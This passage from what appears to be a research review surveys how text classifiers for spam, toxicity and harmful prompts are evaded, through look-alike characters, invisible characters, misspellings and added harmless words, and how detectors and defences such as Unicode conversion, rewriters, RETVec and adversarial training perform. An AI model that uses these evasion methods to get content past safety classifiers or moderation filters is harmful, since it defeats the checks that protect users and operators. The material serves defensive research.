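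Disabling the same four heads had a smaller effect, shrinking the margin by about 40%, or by 46% when a fifth head was also disabled. More than half of the margin therefore did not depend on these heads. The original Llama relies on the same layer, though it weights the heads differently. Fine-tuning evidently adjusted an existing mechanism, as the shared heads in BERT and RoBERTa also suggest.

Fetterman then tested both models on 153 malicious scripts rewritten to do the same thing with different text. Foundation-Sec missed 19 and Llama missed none, although Foundation-Sec had been more accurate on 74 unaltered pairs. In the missed scripts that Fetterman analysed, the layer-12 heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but the feed-forward networks up to that layer added a competing signal that turned the push towards "malicious" into a push towards "benign". Switching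 off the layer-12 heads would remove the part of the model that was still working. The analysis covers only a handful of scripts, and Fetterman could not trace the reversal to any single feed-forward network.

Fetterman also tested unaltered malicious scripts, replacing the suspicious command with a neutral average embedding and recording how the malicious score changed. The score would normally fall. For one command it fell by 1.60 in Llama but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec, which means that fine-tuning had made the model treat the command as mild evidence that a script was harmless. Foundation-Sec then missed all four scripts in which Fetterman had disguised that command by the simplest method. But 13 of the other 15 misses involved a second command, in its full or short form, and the test had not revealed a problem with either form.

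## Whether internal signals predict or reveal a successful evasion

Head ablation explains evasions using altered messages that have already fooled the model. A signal inside the classifier would be more useful if it worked earlier. Before any edit, it might identify fragile messages, which a small change would get past the classifier. It might also distinguish edits that change the classification from those that don't. When a message arrives, it might show that someone has altered it, even though the operator has never seen the original.

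### Fragile messages

The obvious measure of fragility is the score margin, which takes almost no computation. In a word-count filter, the margin determines how many harmless words of a given strength a sender has to add, but not how many spam words the sender has to damage. Suppose such a filter gives two spam messages the same log-odds of +3.0. In the first, one word contributes +4.0 and the rest of the message −1.0. In the second, five words contribute +0.8 each and the rest −1.0.

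| Edit | Message with one strong word | Message with five weaker words |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| One spam word damaged | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| Four spam words damaged | – | −0.2 |
| Twelve harmless words added, at −0.25 each | 0 | 0 |

Inserting twelve harmless words brings each message to the threshold, as expected from their equal margins. But the first message evades the classifier with one look-alike character, while the second needs four.

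To find out how concentrated the evidence is, one can remove each word in turn and see how much margin is left. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, define this as

WDR(w) = f(x without w)ᵧ* − max f(x without w)ᵧ, over all classes y other than y*

Here f is the model's raw score for each class, y* is the class it chose for the full text, and "without w" means the unknown token replaces the word w. A negative value means replacing w changes the verdict. In their example, a hostile film review has a margin of 6.89. The margin is 3.43 without "worst" and 6.76 without "sick", so no single word decides the verdict, although "worst" accounts for about half of the margin. Mosca and colleagues use the measure to detect altered texts, but its lowest value in an unaltered message would also be a natural measure of how fragile the verdict is.

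In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) benchmarked nine attack programs against BERT and RoBERTa. The success rate depended only slightly on the model but differed by more than 20 points between datasets. Film reviews from IMDb, which average about 215 words, took more queries to flip than the 20-word reviews in SST-2, although both tasks have the same two classes. This is expected, since longer texts usually contain more evidence. These dataset averages don't show which individual texts are fragile.

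The programs also attacked each model separately, so the benchmark does not show whether an edit that fools one model fools another. The tokenizer can make a large difference. In the experiments with accented letters, the edits fooled RoBERTa almost every time but the uncased BERT only rarely. A margin measured on a substitute model may therefore be a poor guide to how easily the same message could evade a filter with a different tokenizer.

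### Edits that change the answer

The question-answering experiments of Zhu and colleagues test most directly whether a shift in attention predicts failure. They collected 4,160 cases in which a model had answered correctly before they introduced typing errors, and recorded whether the answer became wrong, which they call a flip. The cases cover four models, four benchmarks and four edit rates. For each of four measurements, they calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a flip change when the measurement rises by one standard deviation. The last column below converts each ratio into the new probability of a flip for a case that starts with a 30% chance.

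| Measurement | Odds ratio | Chance of a flip, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation (new tokens relative to original length) | 1.93 | 45% |
| Share of original tokens that survive | 0.58 | 20% |
| Change in the number of tokens | 1.29 | 36% |
| Diversion ratio | 1.26 | 35% |

All four measurements are related to flips, and fragmentation is the strongest predictor. The paper reports that it is stronger by an order of magnitude, but the share of surviving tokens predicts flips nearly as strongly in the opposite direction, which is unsurprising since both describe the same damage.

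The diversion ratio is a weak predictor in this analysis, though the analysis may underestimate it. Qwen's ratio is about three times Llama's, a gap that has little to do with which model makes more mistakes. The description of the regression mentions no adjustment for the model, so differences between models could hide a stronger relationship within each one. The analysis may also overestimate fragmentation as a predictor, because fragmentation rises with the edit rate and so partly measures how many words the researchers altered.

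When Zhu and colleagues entered fragmentation and the change in token count together, the odds ratio rose to 2.84 for fragmentation and fell to 0.61 for token count. They conclude that fragmentation, not length, causes the damage. Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of this result. BoolQ questions come with a long passage, which gains many tokens even when few of its words change, and the models lost the least accuracy on BoolQ. A large rise in token count may therefore simply indicate that a question comes from BoolQ.

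A smaller analysis has better controls. It covers 237 cases from one maths benchmark, all with swapped letters in 10% of the words, and accounts for differences between models and for repeated problems. The regression included three predictors together: whether an edit hit a numeral, the share of altered tokens, and the diversion ratio. Only the first had a detectable effect. Models flipped in 77% of the cases where an edit hit a numeral and in 33% of the others. The p-value for the diversion ratio was 0.65. With so few cases, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of the share of altered tokens runs from 0.58 to 3.45.

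The numeral result applies only partly to evasion. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the answer for a person too, whereas an evasion by definition leaves the message the same for its readers. The earlier experiment with irrelevant sentences is a closer parallel, because the researchers chose which part of the problem to damage. Swapping letters in the needed part lowered the score by 18.5 points more than swapping them in the irrelevant sentence (confidence interval 12.2 to 25.0), although some of the swaps in the needed part may again have changed numerals. Attention moved to the fragments in both cases, so an alarm that monitored only the diversion ratio would also go off for harmless edits.

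The natural next step would be to test, on a spam or toxicity classifier, whether the shift in attention helps predict flips once the original score margin is known. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the studies of detectors for altered text did this. Zhu and colleagues studied question answering and did not include the models' initial confidence among their predictors. The detector studies used film and business reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences, and Mosca and colleagues name hate speech as an application that still needs testing.

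### Detectors that remove or replace words

A detector is a second program that labels a message as altered or unaltered. Researchers usually build one by attacking a classifier, collecting the altered texts that fooled it, and mixing them with unaltered texts.

Mosca and colleagues' detector relies on the fact that attack programs change as few words as possible, so each changed word must have a large effect on the classifier's output. In their example, the program replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly" in a film review, and the classifier then labeled the review positive with a margin of 4.02. Removing either new word changes the verdict back, with a WDR of −3.64 for "tough" and −2.75 for "silly". No word in the original review had a negative WDR. The detector sorts the values for all the words in a text and passes them to a set of 29 small decision trees, which learn what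 the values look like in altered texts.

On IMDb reviews, with DistilBERT as the classifier, the detector caught 95.2% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the unaltered ones. It also worked on other models, datasets and word-substitution programs without retraining, with F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.96. It did worst on short reviews of films. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter, and removing one can change the classification even if nobody has altered the text, which makes the review look like an altered one.

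False alarms matter more in practice than one would expect from the F1 scores, because half of the test texts were altered. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming messages are altered. At the rates above, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 altered messages but also flag about 1,040 unaltered ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The detector must also run the classifier once for every word in the message.

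Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, replace each word with something more plausible than an unknown token. They hide one word at a time and use RoBERTa to predict three words for the gap. The classifier then labels every refilled text, and the detector calculates the share that get the same label as the original. A four-word message produces 12 refilled texts, so if the label changes in three of them, the share is 0.75. Unaltered texts mostly score close to 1.0, and altered ones tend to score lower because ordinary words replace the damaging ones. An average news article in their tests has 43 words and requires 129 runs of the classifier.

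### Detectors that look inside the model

*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) bases its detector on attention heads. For each text, the method looks for a small set of heads that is enough to produce the model's classification. It multiplies the output of each of BERT's 144 heads by a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers over ten rounds to favour that classification, and keeps the heads whose numbers grow fastest, usually 20 to 40 of them.

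The detector uses three kinds of information about this set. The first is the 144 numbers themselves. The second is whether the verdict stays the same when the method reverses the choice of heads in the middle third of the layers, switching the selected ones off and the others on. The third is how many small classifiers, one attached to each earlier layer, agree with the verdict. Across ten datasets, the detector was right about 73% to 92% of the time with all three, and 66% to 83% of the time with the 144 numbers alone.

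Some of these clues are inconsistent. Reversing the middle heads changed the model's prediction for 96% of the altered texts and 3% of the unaltered ones in one dataset, but for 1.0% of the altered texts and 5.7% of the unaltered ones in another. When Biju and colleagues plotted the selected heads in two dimensions, the texts clustered by the class the model predicted, and altered texts landed among unaltered texts of the class the model had wrongly assigned to them. Within a cluster, altered and unaltered texts were only moderately separate. The choice of heads therefore seems to reflect mainly the model's prediction, and to a lesser degree whether an edit caused a wrong one.

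The comparison is also weak because all the altered texts had fooled the model, while it had classified all the unaltered ones correctly. A detector could therefore do well by recognising misclassified texts, whatever caused the error. Adding unaltered texts that the model misclassified and altered texts that it classified correctly would show whether the detector recognises editing. The detector also depends on training with similar attacks. When it trained on a quarter of the eleven attack types, its accuracy on the others was 57% to 67%, and with three quarters it was 67% to 84%. Biju and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the smaller amount of training data.

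In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use gradients instead of attention. They measure how much the predicted class's score would change if a word's embedding changed slightly, a quantity called saliency. They reason that gradient-based attacks change the words with the largest gradients the most, so those words should leave a recognisable pattern. The detector calculates saliency in four ways, passes each set of values to a separate small network, and combines the four results. On word substitutions against BERT, its F1 was between 0.90 and 0.98, usually a few points higher than that of Mosca and colleagues' detector. It takes about 60 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT itself.

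Colombo and colleagues' detector needs no altered examples for training. It measures how far the message's vector in the model's last layer lies from the vectors of training texts in the predicted class. It does this by drawing thousands of random planes and recording the share of those texts that fall on the same side as the message. An unusual message has fewer training texts on its side of most planes than a message in the middle of its class.

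At a threshold that caught 90% of altered texts, the detector also flagged 32.1% of unaltered texts for BERT and 29.0% for RoBERTa. A simpler distance measure, using only the classifier's raw score for each class, flagged 32.3% and 31.9%. A two-class task has only two such scores, which give little information beyond the verdict and its margin. Using the full vector of 768 numbers therefore reduced false alarms by only 0.2 percentage points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa, which is small compared with the variation between attacks and datasets. This is the closest the detector studies come to comparing an internal signal with the score margin, and the margin does nearly as well.

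### Misspellings, look-alikes and added words

Most of these detectors target word substitutions, which leave a text made entirely of normal words. The table shows how they did on edits inside words. The first column of results covers letter edits such as swaps and deletions, and the second covers VIPER, which replaces characters with visually similar ones.

| Detector | Signal | Letter edits (accuracy) | VIPER (F1) |
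|---|---|---|---|
| Biju and colleagues | Heads sufficient for the verdict | 65% to 96% | – |
| Mosca and colleagues | Margin left after removing each word | 80% to 92% | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verdict after refilling each word | 89% to 96% | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Gradient for each word | – | 0.85 |

Mosca and colleagues tested only word substitutions and state that their method does not cover character edits. The figures in their row come from later tests by Zhang and colleagues, who used DeepWordBug's misspellings, and by Shen and colleagues. Both later studies also include a third detector, which replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the score drops. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tests on misspellings because it could not find synonyms for some misspelled words.

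The studies disagree about which edits are harder to detect. In the eight combinations of model and dataset that Zhang and colleagues report for news articles and IMDb reviews, both detectors did worse on DeepWordBug's misspellings than on the word substitutions of Jin and colleagues' TextFooler. Shen and colleagues also found look-alikes harder to detect than substitutions. Colombo and colleagues found substitutions harder on average, although their detector did worst on a misspelling attack on SST-2, where it flagged over 70% of unaltered texts to catch 90% of altered ones. Difficulty seems to depend on the combination of detector, attack and dataset.

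It is surprising that removing words reveals misspellings. A word-count filter already ignores a broken word, so removing it changes nothing. The method can work on a transformer if the word's fragments push the verdict in the wrong direction, as they seemed to do when Zhu and colleagues restored the original attention and the answers got worse. The detector might also be picking up a simpler signal, a small margin, which lowers the values for every word. Altered texts tend to have small margins because attack programs stop as soon as the verdict changes.

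Benign insertion is a harder case, and none of these studies reports a separate result for it. In the earlier example of a word-count filter, twenty harmless words at −0.25 each lowered a message's score from +4.0 to −1.0. Removing any one of them raises the score only to −0.75, which still passes. A detector that looks for words with a suspiciously large effect would therefore find none among the insertions. Mosca and colleagues expected that defences like theirs could lead to attacks that don't rely on a few influential words, and benign insertion already worked that way in 2004.

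### Finding a broken word without being able to repair it

Zhu and colleagues built a detector that identifies individual altered words, rather than whole messages, from the altered text alone. It looks for words that are rare, that a small language model assigns low probability, or that split into unusually many tokens for their length. A majority vote of the three signals identified words with swapped letters with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for token splitting alone. The test texts were clean benchmark questions before the edits, whereas real email also contains surnames, product codes and slang, which split into many tokens even when unaltered.

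They then tried to repair the flagged words by replacing each with the most frequent dictionary word at most two letter changes away. This restored the original word 67% of the time. A more cautious version, which allowed one change and left a word alone if it had no good candidate, restored 70%. Neither version significantly improved accuracy in any of the eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks, and in one combination the repair made accuracy significantly worse. The repair did no harm on unaltered questions.

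A method that restores 67% of altered words usually fails to restore a whole maths problem. At a 10% edit rate, a problem of about 45 words has four or five altered words, and the chance of restoring all of four is 0.67⁴, or 20%. A wrong repair can also do more harm than a fragment, because it inserts a normal-looking word with a different meaning. Numerals are even harder to repair, because a number with two swapped digits is still a valid number, so no detector can spot the swap and no dictionary can correct it.

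Other repairs were no more reliable in tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 questions per condition. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on BoolQ, but lowered accuracy further when the errors were swapped letters. Asking the model to correct the text itself recovered half of the accuracy lost to wrong-key typos on the maths problems, but cut accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote passages that contained the answer.

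When the researchers put the original tokens back, accuracy returned to its original level. The damage is therefore entirely in the input, and the difficulty is recovering the original text. Look-alike characters should be easier to repair than typing errors, because a Cyrillic letter in an English word can be detected from its code point, and the Latin letter it imitates is usually obvious.

### Setting off false alarms

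Detectors can be attacked too. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) adds words to a text so that a detector reports an attack while the classifier still labels the text correctly. A moderator who keeps checking these reports and finding nothing wrong may stop trusting the detector, or its operator may switch it off. Poisoning a spam filter until its user gives up on it has a similar aim.

The program ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence drops without them. It has BERT suggest words to insert next to the top-ranked word, and looks for a suggestion that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does, it keeps the one that moves the detector's score the most and goes on to the next position. It needs the scores of both the classifier and the detector, which a spammer probing a commercial filter would not have.

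Rusert tested it on three detectors: the word-removal detector by Mosca and colleagues, the synonym detector, and one that adds a fixed disturbance to the embeddings and checks whether the prediction changes. The table gives, for each detector, the percentage-point drop in the share of texts it correctly left unflagged.

| Dataset (average length) | Word removal | Synonyms | Fixed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
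| SST-2 reviews (20 words) | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews (21 words) | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| AG News articles (43 words) | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| IMDb reviews (215 words) | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |

In the same tests, the classifiers' accuracy rose by an average of 3 to 8 points, because the program rejects any word that would cause a wrong classification. The word-removal detector was much more vulnerable on short texts, where one extra word is a larger change. Training it on texts from the attack helped only slightly. On new Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the share of texts it correctly left unflagged rose from 3–11% to 12–16%.

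Three people then judged whether texts had been attacked, while able to see the classifier's and detector's verdicts. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary word-substitution attack and 41% of Rusert's texts. Their agreement with one another was only fair, and there were just 40 texts of each kind.

Whether these are false alarms depends on what the detector is meant to find. Someone did alter the texts, so a detector of altered text is right to flag them. The alarms are false only if the detector is meant to find successful evasions. None of the three detectors separates successful evasions from failed ones, and their training or tuning did little to teach them to, since the altered texts they had to recognise had fooled a classifier.

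Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier is very confident, because evasions usually leave the classifier unsure, while his own attack does not lower its confidence. On AG News, with a confidence cut-off of about 0.9, the synonym detector correctly raised no alarm on 82.6% of the texts with added words, up from 34.9%. However, the share of real evasions it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The classifier's confidence is another form of the score margin, so the distinction between successful evasions and harmless edits came mostly from the simplest signal.

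A sender can get around this check by continuing to edit after the verdict has changed, until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. Sometimes the extra editing is unnecessary. The altered film review in Mosca and colleagues' example had a margin of 4.02, which corresponds to 98% confidence, so the check would have dismissed a correct alarm.

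## Defences against altered text and what they cost

A look-alike character changes how the tokenizer splits a word, before the model computes any attention weights, so the most direct defence is to undo the edit before the tokenizer runs. An operator can also choose a model whose representation of a word changes little when one letter is altered, or train the classifier on altered messages.

### Converting look-alikes to a standard form

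The usual starting point is the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), which defines a "skeleton" for any piece of text. Two texts are confusable if they have the same skeleton. A program computes it as follows:

1. Put the characters in the order in which the screen displays them.
2. Split accented letters into a plain letter and an accent mark.
3. Delete invisible characters.
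4. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, using the list of confusables.
5. Repeat the second step, in case the replacements include accented letters.

Suppose someone sends "free garden tickets today" with a Cyrillic "e" in "free" and a zero-width space in the middle of that word.

| Stage | Code points |
|---|---|
| As sent | U+0066, U+0072, U+200B, U+0435, U+0065 |
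| Invisible character deleted | U+0066, U+0072, U+0435, U+0065 |
| Look-alike replaced | U+0066, U+0072, U+0065, U+0065 |

The last row is the normal spelling, so the tokenizer produces the familiar token again. In the naive Bayes filter from the first section, the spam probability rises from 0.5 back to 0.91.

The confusables.txt list has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. NFKC, a common Unicode conversion, turns stylistic variants such as full-width letters into plain ones. The two map some characters differently, so a program that applies both can get different results depending on the order.

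The Unicode Consortium designed the skeleton for comparing names, such as domain names, and warns against using it as replacement text. One reason is that the list also merges ordinary characters. It maps the digit 1 to the lowercase letter "l", so "11 tickets" would become "ll tickets". A filter needs either a narrower conversion or a classifier trained on skeletons.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a narrower converter for a Polish safety classifier that labels text in five categories, such as hate and self-harm. The converter replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, removes spaces between the letters of a word, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers alone. The classifier makes one prediction per prompt in each category. The researchers made six kinds of edit to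 520 harmful prompts and counted how many of these predictions changed.

| Edit | Predictions changed, no converter | Predictions changed, with converter |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits used as letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several edits combined | 12.4% | 7.8% |
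| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

An edit can also change a prediction by removing a wrong label, which is not an evasion. But the F1 score, averaged over the categories, follows the same pattern. It was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts, 0.405 on average after the edits, and 0.473 with the converter.

The perfect result for look-alikes is limited evidence for the converter, because it reversed replacements that the researchers had made themselves. Górski and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the converter would stop a sender who adapts to it. The classifier had also seen three of the six edits in training, so a classifier without that training might have done worse. The combined edits, which are probably closer to what a determined sender would write, still changed 7.8% of predictions.

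All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test can't show whether the converter causes false alarms on harmless messages. The classifier already wrongly flagged between 11% and 86% of the acceptable texts on four public benchmarks, although many of the acceptable texts in the benchmark with the 86% rate contained profanity.

The converter also does nothing against benign insertion, because the inserted words have normal spelling. They pass through unchanged and still lower the score.

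### What conversion loses

A lot of legitimate writing contains unusual characters. The Russian word for litter consists of three Cyrillic letters that look like the Latin c, o and p, so a converter that replaced every look-alike would turn it into "cop". An operator can avoid this by converting only words that mix scripts. Under the Unicode Consortium's test, a word mixes scripts if no single script covers all its characters.

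The mixed-script test catches "free" with one Cyrillic letter. It misses "circ1e", because digits belong to every script, and "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. It also flags names that mix scripts on purpose, such as "Toys-Я-Us". A stricter test could flag any word that could be spelled with look-alike letters from another alphabet, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this would flag many legitimate words, since Latin and Cyrillic share so many letter shapes.

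Deleting invisible characters can change the meaning of a word. Persian uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, to control how letters connect. In the Unicode Standard's example, a Persian word means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it.

Restoring missing accents and stripping added ones both cause problems. The Polish words "sąd" (court) and "sad" (orchard) differ only in an accent, so if a sender removes it, a converter can't tell which word the sender meant. For this reason, Górski and colleagues left missing accents alone, and the classifier still performed fairly well. A tokenizer that strips accents itself, as uncased BERT does, protects against edits that add accents to English words, but it would make the two Polish words identical.

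Conversion also removes signs that someone disguised a word, and those signs can be useful evidence. In the small DistilBERT test described earlier, the filter caught a spam message with digits in place of letters but missed it without them. An operator can keep this evidence by counting the characters the converter replaces and passing the count to the classifier as an extra feature.

### Word lists and language models

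An older approach looks only for particular words. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, who had lowered Perspective's scores by disguising offensive words in 24 hostile comments, also wrote a program that searched each comment for approximate matches to 23 listed words and phrases, corrected them, and sent the result to Perspective. The average score returned to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments in the milder of their two sets and for 20 in the harsher set. Processing took about twice as long.

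This was close to a best case, because the researchers had drawn up the list from the same 24 comments. Disguised words that are not on the list would not be corrected. The researchers also tested only hostile comments, so the results don't show how often an innocent word that resembles a listed one would be wrongly corrected.

A language model can convert look-alike characters back to Latin letters without a list of substitutions. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In the direct method, the model identifies which characters to replace with Latin letters. In the indirect method, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with a blank, and the model fills in the blanks. The paper tests GPT-4o-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both since overtaken by newer models, with a few examples in each prompt.

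The researchers tested how well this helps hate speech detectors, using the 700 real tweets and four of the detectors from their earlier study. The table gives each detector's F1.

| Text given to the detector | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, filling blanks | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Llama, direct | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
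| GPT-4o-mini, filling blanks | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Corrected by people | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

All four detectors did almost as well on text that GPT-4o-mini converted directly as on text corrected by humans. The Llama model was much less reliable, and three detectors did worse on text where it had filled in the blanks than on the original tweets. Filling in blanks is harder because some words consisted entirely of look-alikes, so only blanks were left.

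Cooper and colleagues also tried four existing tools, and no detector scored above 0.52 on the tools' output. Two of the tools apply standard Unicode forms, which leave Cyrillic letters unchanged. The other two transliterate Cyrillic into Latin by sound, so the letter that looks like "p" becomes "r". None uses a table of look-alikes such as Unicode's confusables list, so the comparison does not show that a language model is better than such a table. A language model does have one clear advantage, because it can use context to repair characters missing from the table.

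Large language models are much slower than small classifiers, so running one on every message would defeat much of the purpose of using a small classifier. An operator could run the large model only on messages that contain mixed-script words. The model might also change text it should leave alone, as Llama did in Zhu and colleagues' repair tests.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) trained a smaller model, the 220-million-parameter T5, to undo edits. The researchers ran TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms, on a classifier's training texts and taught T5 to turn each altered version back into the original. The training data also included the half-finished versions TextFooler produced along the way, and unaltered texts, which T5 had to leave unchanged. The rewritten text then goes to the original classifier, which needs no retraining.

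| Evasion success rate | Film reviews, no defence | Film reviews, rewritten | News articles, no defence | News articles, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 95.2% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 27.0% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 81.4% | 74.7% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| TextBugger (both) | 68.7% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 36.1% |

The attack programs could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit, so this test was harder than the one on the Polish classifier. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than half a point. The rewriter helped against misspellings even though it was trained only on synonyms, but about three quarters of the misspelling attacks on film reviews still succeeded.

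The protection partly carried over to another task. The rewriter trained on film reviews lowered TextFooler's success rate against the news classifier to 69.2%, compared with 27.0% for the one trained on news. A version with 3 billion parameters resisted attacks better than the 220-million one but needed more computing power. Even the smaller rewriter raised the time per text to 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. Gupta and colleagues did not test the rewriter on toxicity, and they advise thorough testing before using it there. None of the attacks inserted harmless words. A rewriter would have to learn to delete those, and it might then also delete harmless sentences that matter to the meaning.

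### Reading characters instead of word pieces

Some models avoid fragmentation by not using word pieces. A character-level model reads one character at a time, and a byte-level model such as Google's ByT5 reads one byte at a time. Neither has a word vocabulary that an altered spelling could be missing from, so one look-alike changes one or two positions and leaves the rest of the word intact. This is why DeepWordBug's edits did much less damage to the character-level spam filter than to the word-level one.

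Reading text character by character makes the input longer. "Free garden tickets today" is four tokens for BERT, leaving out the special ones, but 25 characters including spaces. Since each position attends to all positions, a single attention head needs 625 weights instead of 16.

Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe a compromise developed at Google that reads characters but still gives the classifier one vector per word. It writes each character's code point as 24 binary digits and joins up to 16 characters, for 384 digits per word. The Latin "e" and its Cyrillic look-alike differ in three of their 24 digits, so swapping one "e" in "free" changes three of the 96 digits that encode its letters. The digits don't represent shape, though, so swapping in a letter that looks quite different may change even fewer.

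A small network with 230,000 parameters then compresses the 384 digits to 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on words from 157 languages, with random typos in up to a quarter of a word's characters. The training pulls the vectors of two versions of the same word together and pushes the vectors of different words apart, so a misspelled word's vector ends up near that of the correct spelling.

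They tested this by training the same small BERT on news articles with different ways of turning text into vectors, then running three programs that edit characters.

| Input method | Accuracy before the attack | Evasion success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece (word pieces) | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding (word pieces) | 90.8% | 67.8% |
| Whole words | 89.4% | 63.9% |
| fastText (averages the vectors of a word's parts) | 92.6% | 56.3% |
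| RETVec without its small network | 93.0% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 44.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the binary code, since the small network lowers the attack success rate by less than a percentage point. The network helped more in a separate test with random typos, where it improved resilience by up to 15%. RETVec was weakest against deleted letters, probably because each character has a fixed place in the code and a deletion shifts all the later ones.

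The strongest evidence for any of these defences in practice comes from Google's spam filtering. Bursztein and colleagues retrained a transformer in the company's e-mail filter, changing only the input method from SentencePiece to RETVec. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.80%, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed and responded 30% faster. Recall rose by only about 0.51 points, which implies that the old version missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one 0.8%. The test used Google's internal data, and the paper doesn't break the result down by type of edit, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from disguised words.

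RETVec encodes one word at a time, so it still depends on spaces to separate words. Extra harmless words reach the classifier as clearly as the harmful ones. Switching to RETVec also means training a new model, because an existing BERT works only with its own tokenizer. When the researchers pretrained a full-size BERT with RETVec, it averaged 79.1 on a set of standard language tasks, compared with 79.6 with SentencePiece. They have not found a good way to use RETVec in models that generate text, so for now it can't be used for moderation with general language models.

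### Training on altered messages

Adversarial training adds altered messages with their correct labels to the classifier's training data. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, were among the first to test it on toxicity. They listed 50,000 words associated with toxic comments, then altered the words by scrambling letters, replacing some letters with look-alikes or substituting a word with a similar spelling. Separately, they inserted "distractors" by copying harmless stretches of a comment to its end. Ten people rated the toxicity of samples of the original and altered comments, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

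The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that BERT caught.

| Comments tested | Normal training | Trained on the same kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 60.8% | 69.7% |
| Inserted distractors | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Both | 60.4% | 76.5% |

BERT caught 91.4% of the toxic comments in their original form. Training recovered about two thirds of the small loss from distractors, but less than a third of the loss from altered characters. The distractors were weak because they repeated the comment's own words. The words that Gröndahl and colleagues took from non-hateful texts did far more damage, and for some detectors, training on padded texts repaired only part of that damage.

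After training on both kinds of edit, BERT still caught 90.4% of the unaltered toxic comments, but its F1 on unaltered text fell from 0.685 to 0.653. These figures imply about 15% more false alarms on unaltered comments. Kurita and colleagues also point out that the defender has to guess which words a sender will disguise.

To avoid that, they also trained a transformer to predict the original words from altered ones, using the rest of the sentence. It needs this context because "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. With no further adversarial training, a classifier built on this model caught 64.2% of the toxic comments with altered characters, slightly more than BERT, but only 81.0% of those with distractors, compared with 88.2% for BERT. Averaging the two models' probabilities worked better than using either alone. After training on both kinds of edit, the averaged models caught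 79.9% of comments that contained both, compared with 76.5% for BERT and 73.3% for the other model.

A later program, ToxicTrap, produces harder training examples by searching for the most damaging edits. Bespalov and colleagues used it to replace the most important words with synonyms or change their characters, including by swapping in look-alikes. They trained classifiers on these examples and then ran the attack again on the retrained models.

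| Evasion success rate | Before | After training on ToxicTrap | After training on five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 72.2% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | – |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% | – |

The defence worked well on tweets but much less well on Wikipedia comments. Training on ToxicTrap alone did not lower recall on ordinary text, but training on the five other attacks lowered it from 0.71 to 0.64 on average over the three classes of tweet.

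The last column gives only limited evidence that the protection carries over to new attacks, because ToxicTrap, though absent from training, combines kinds of edit that the training attacks already use. Three of the five training attacks replace words with synonyms, one misspells them, and one does both and also uses look-alikes. Bespalov and colleagues acknowledge this overlap when they suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. Kurita and colleagues cite machine translation research in which training on artificial spelling errors helped with similar errors but not with naturally occurring ones. The results also don't show whether the protection works against benign insertion, because none of ToxicTrap's edits adds harmless sentences.

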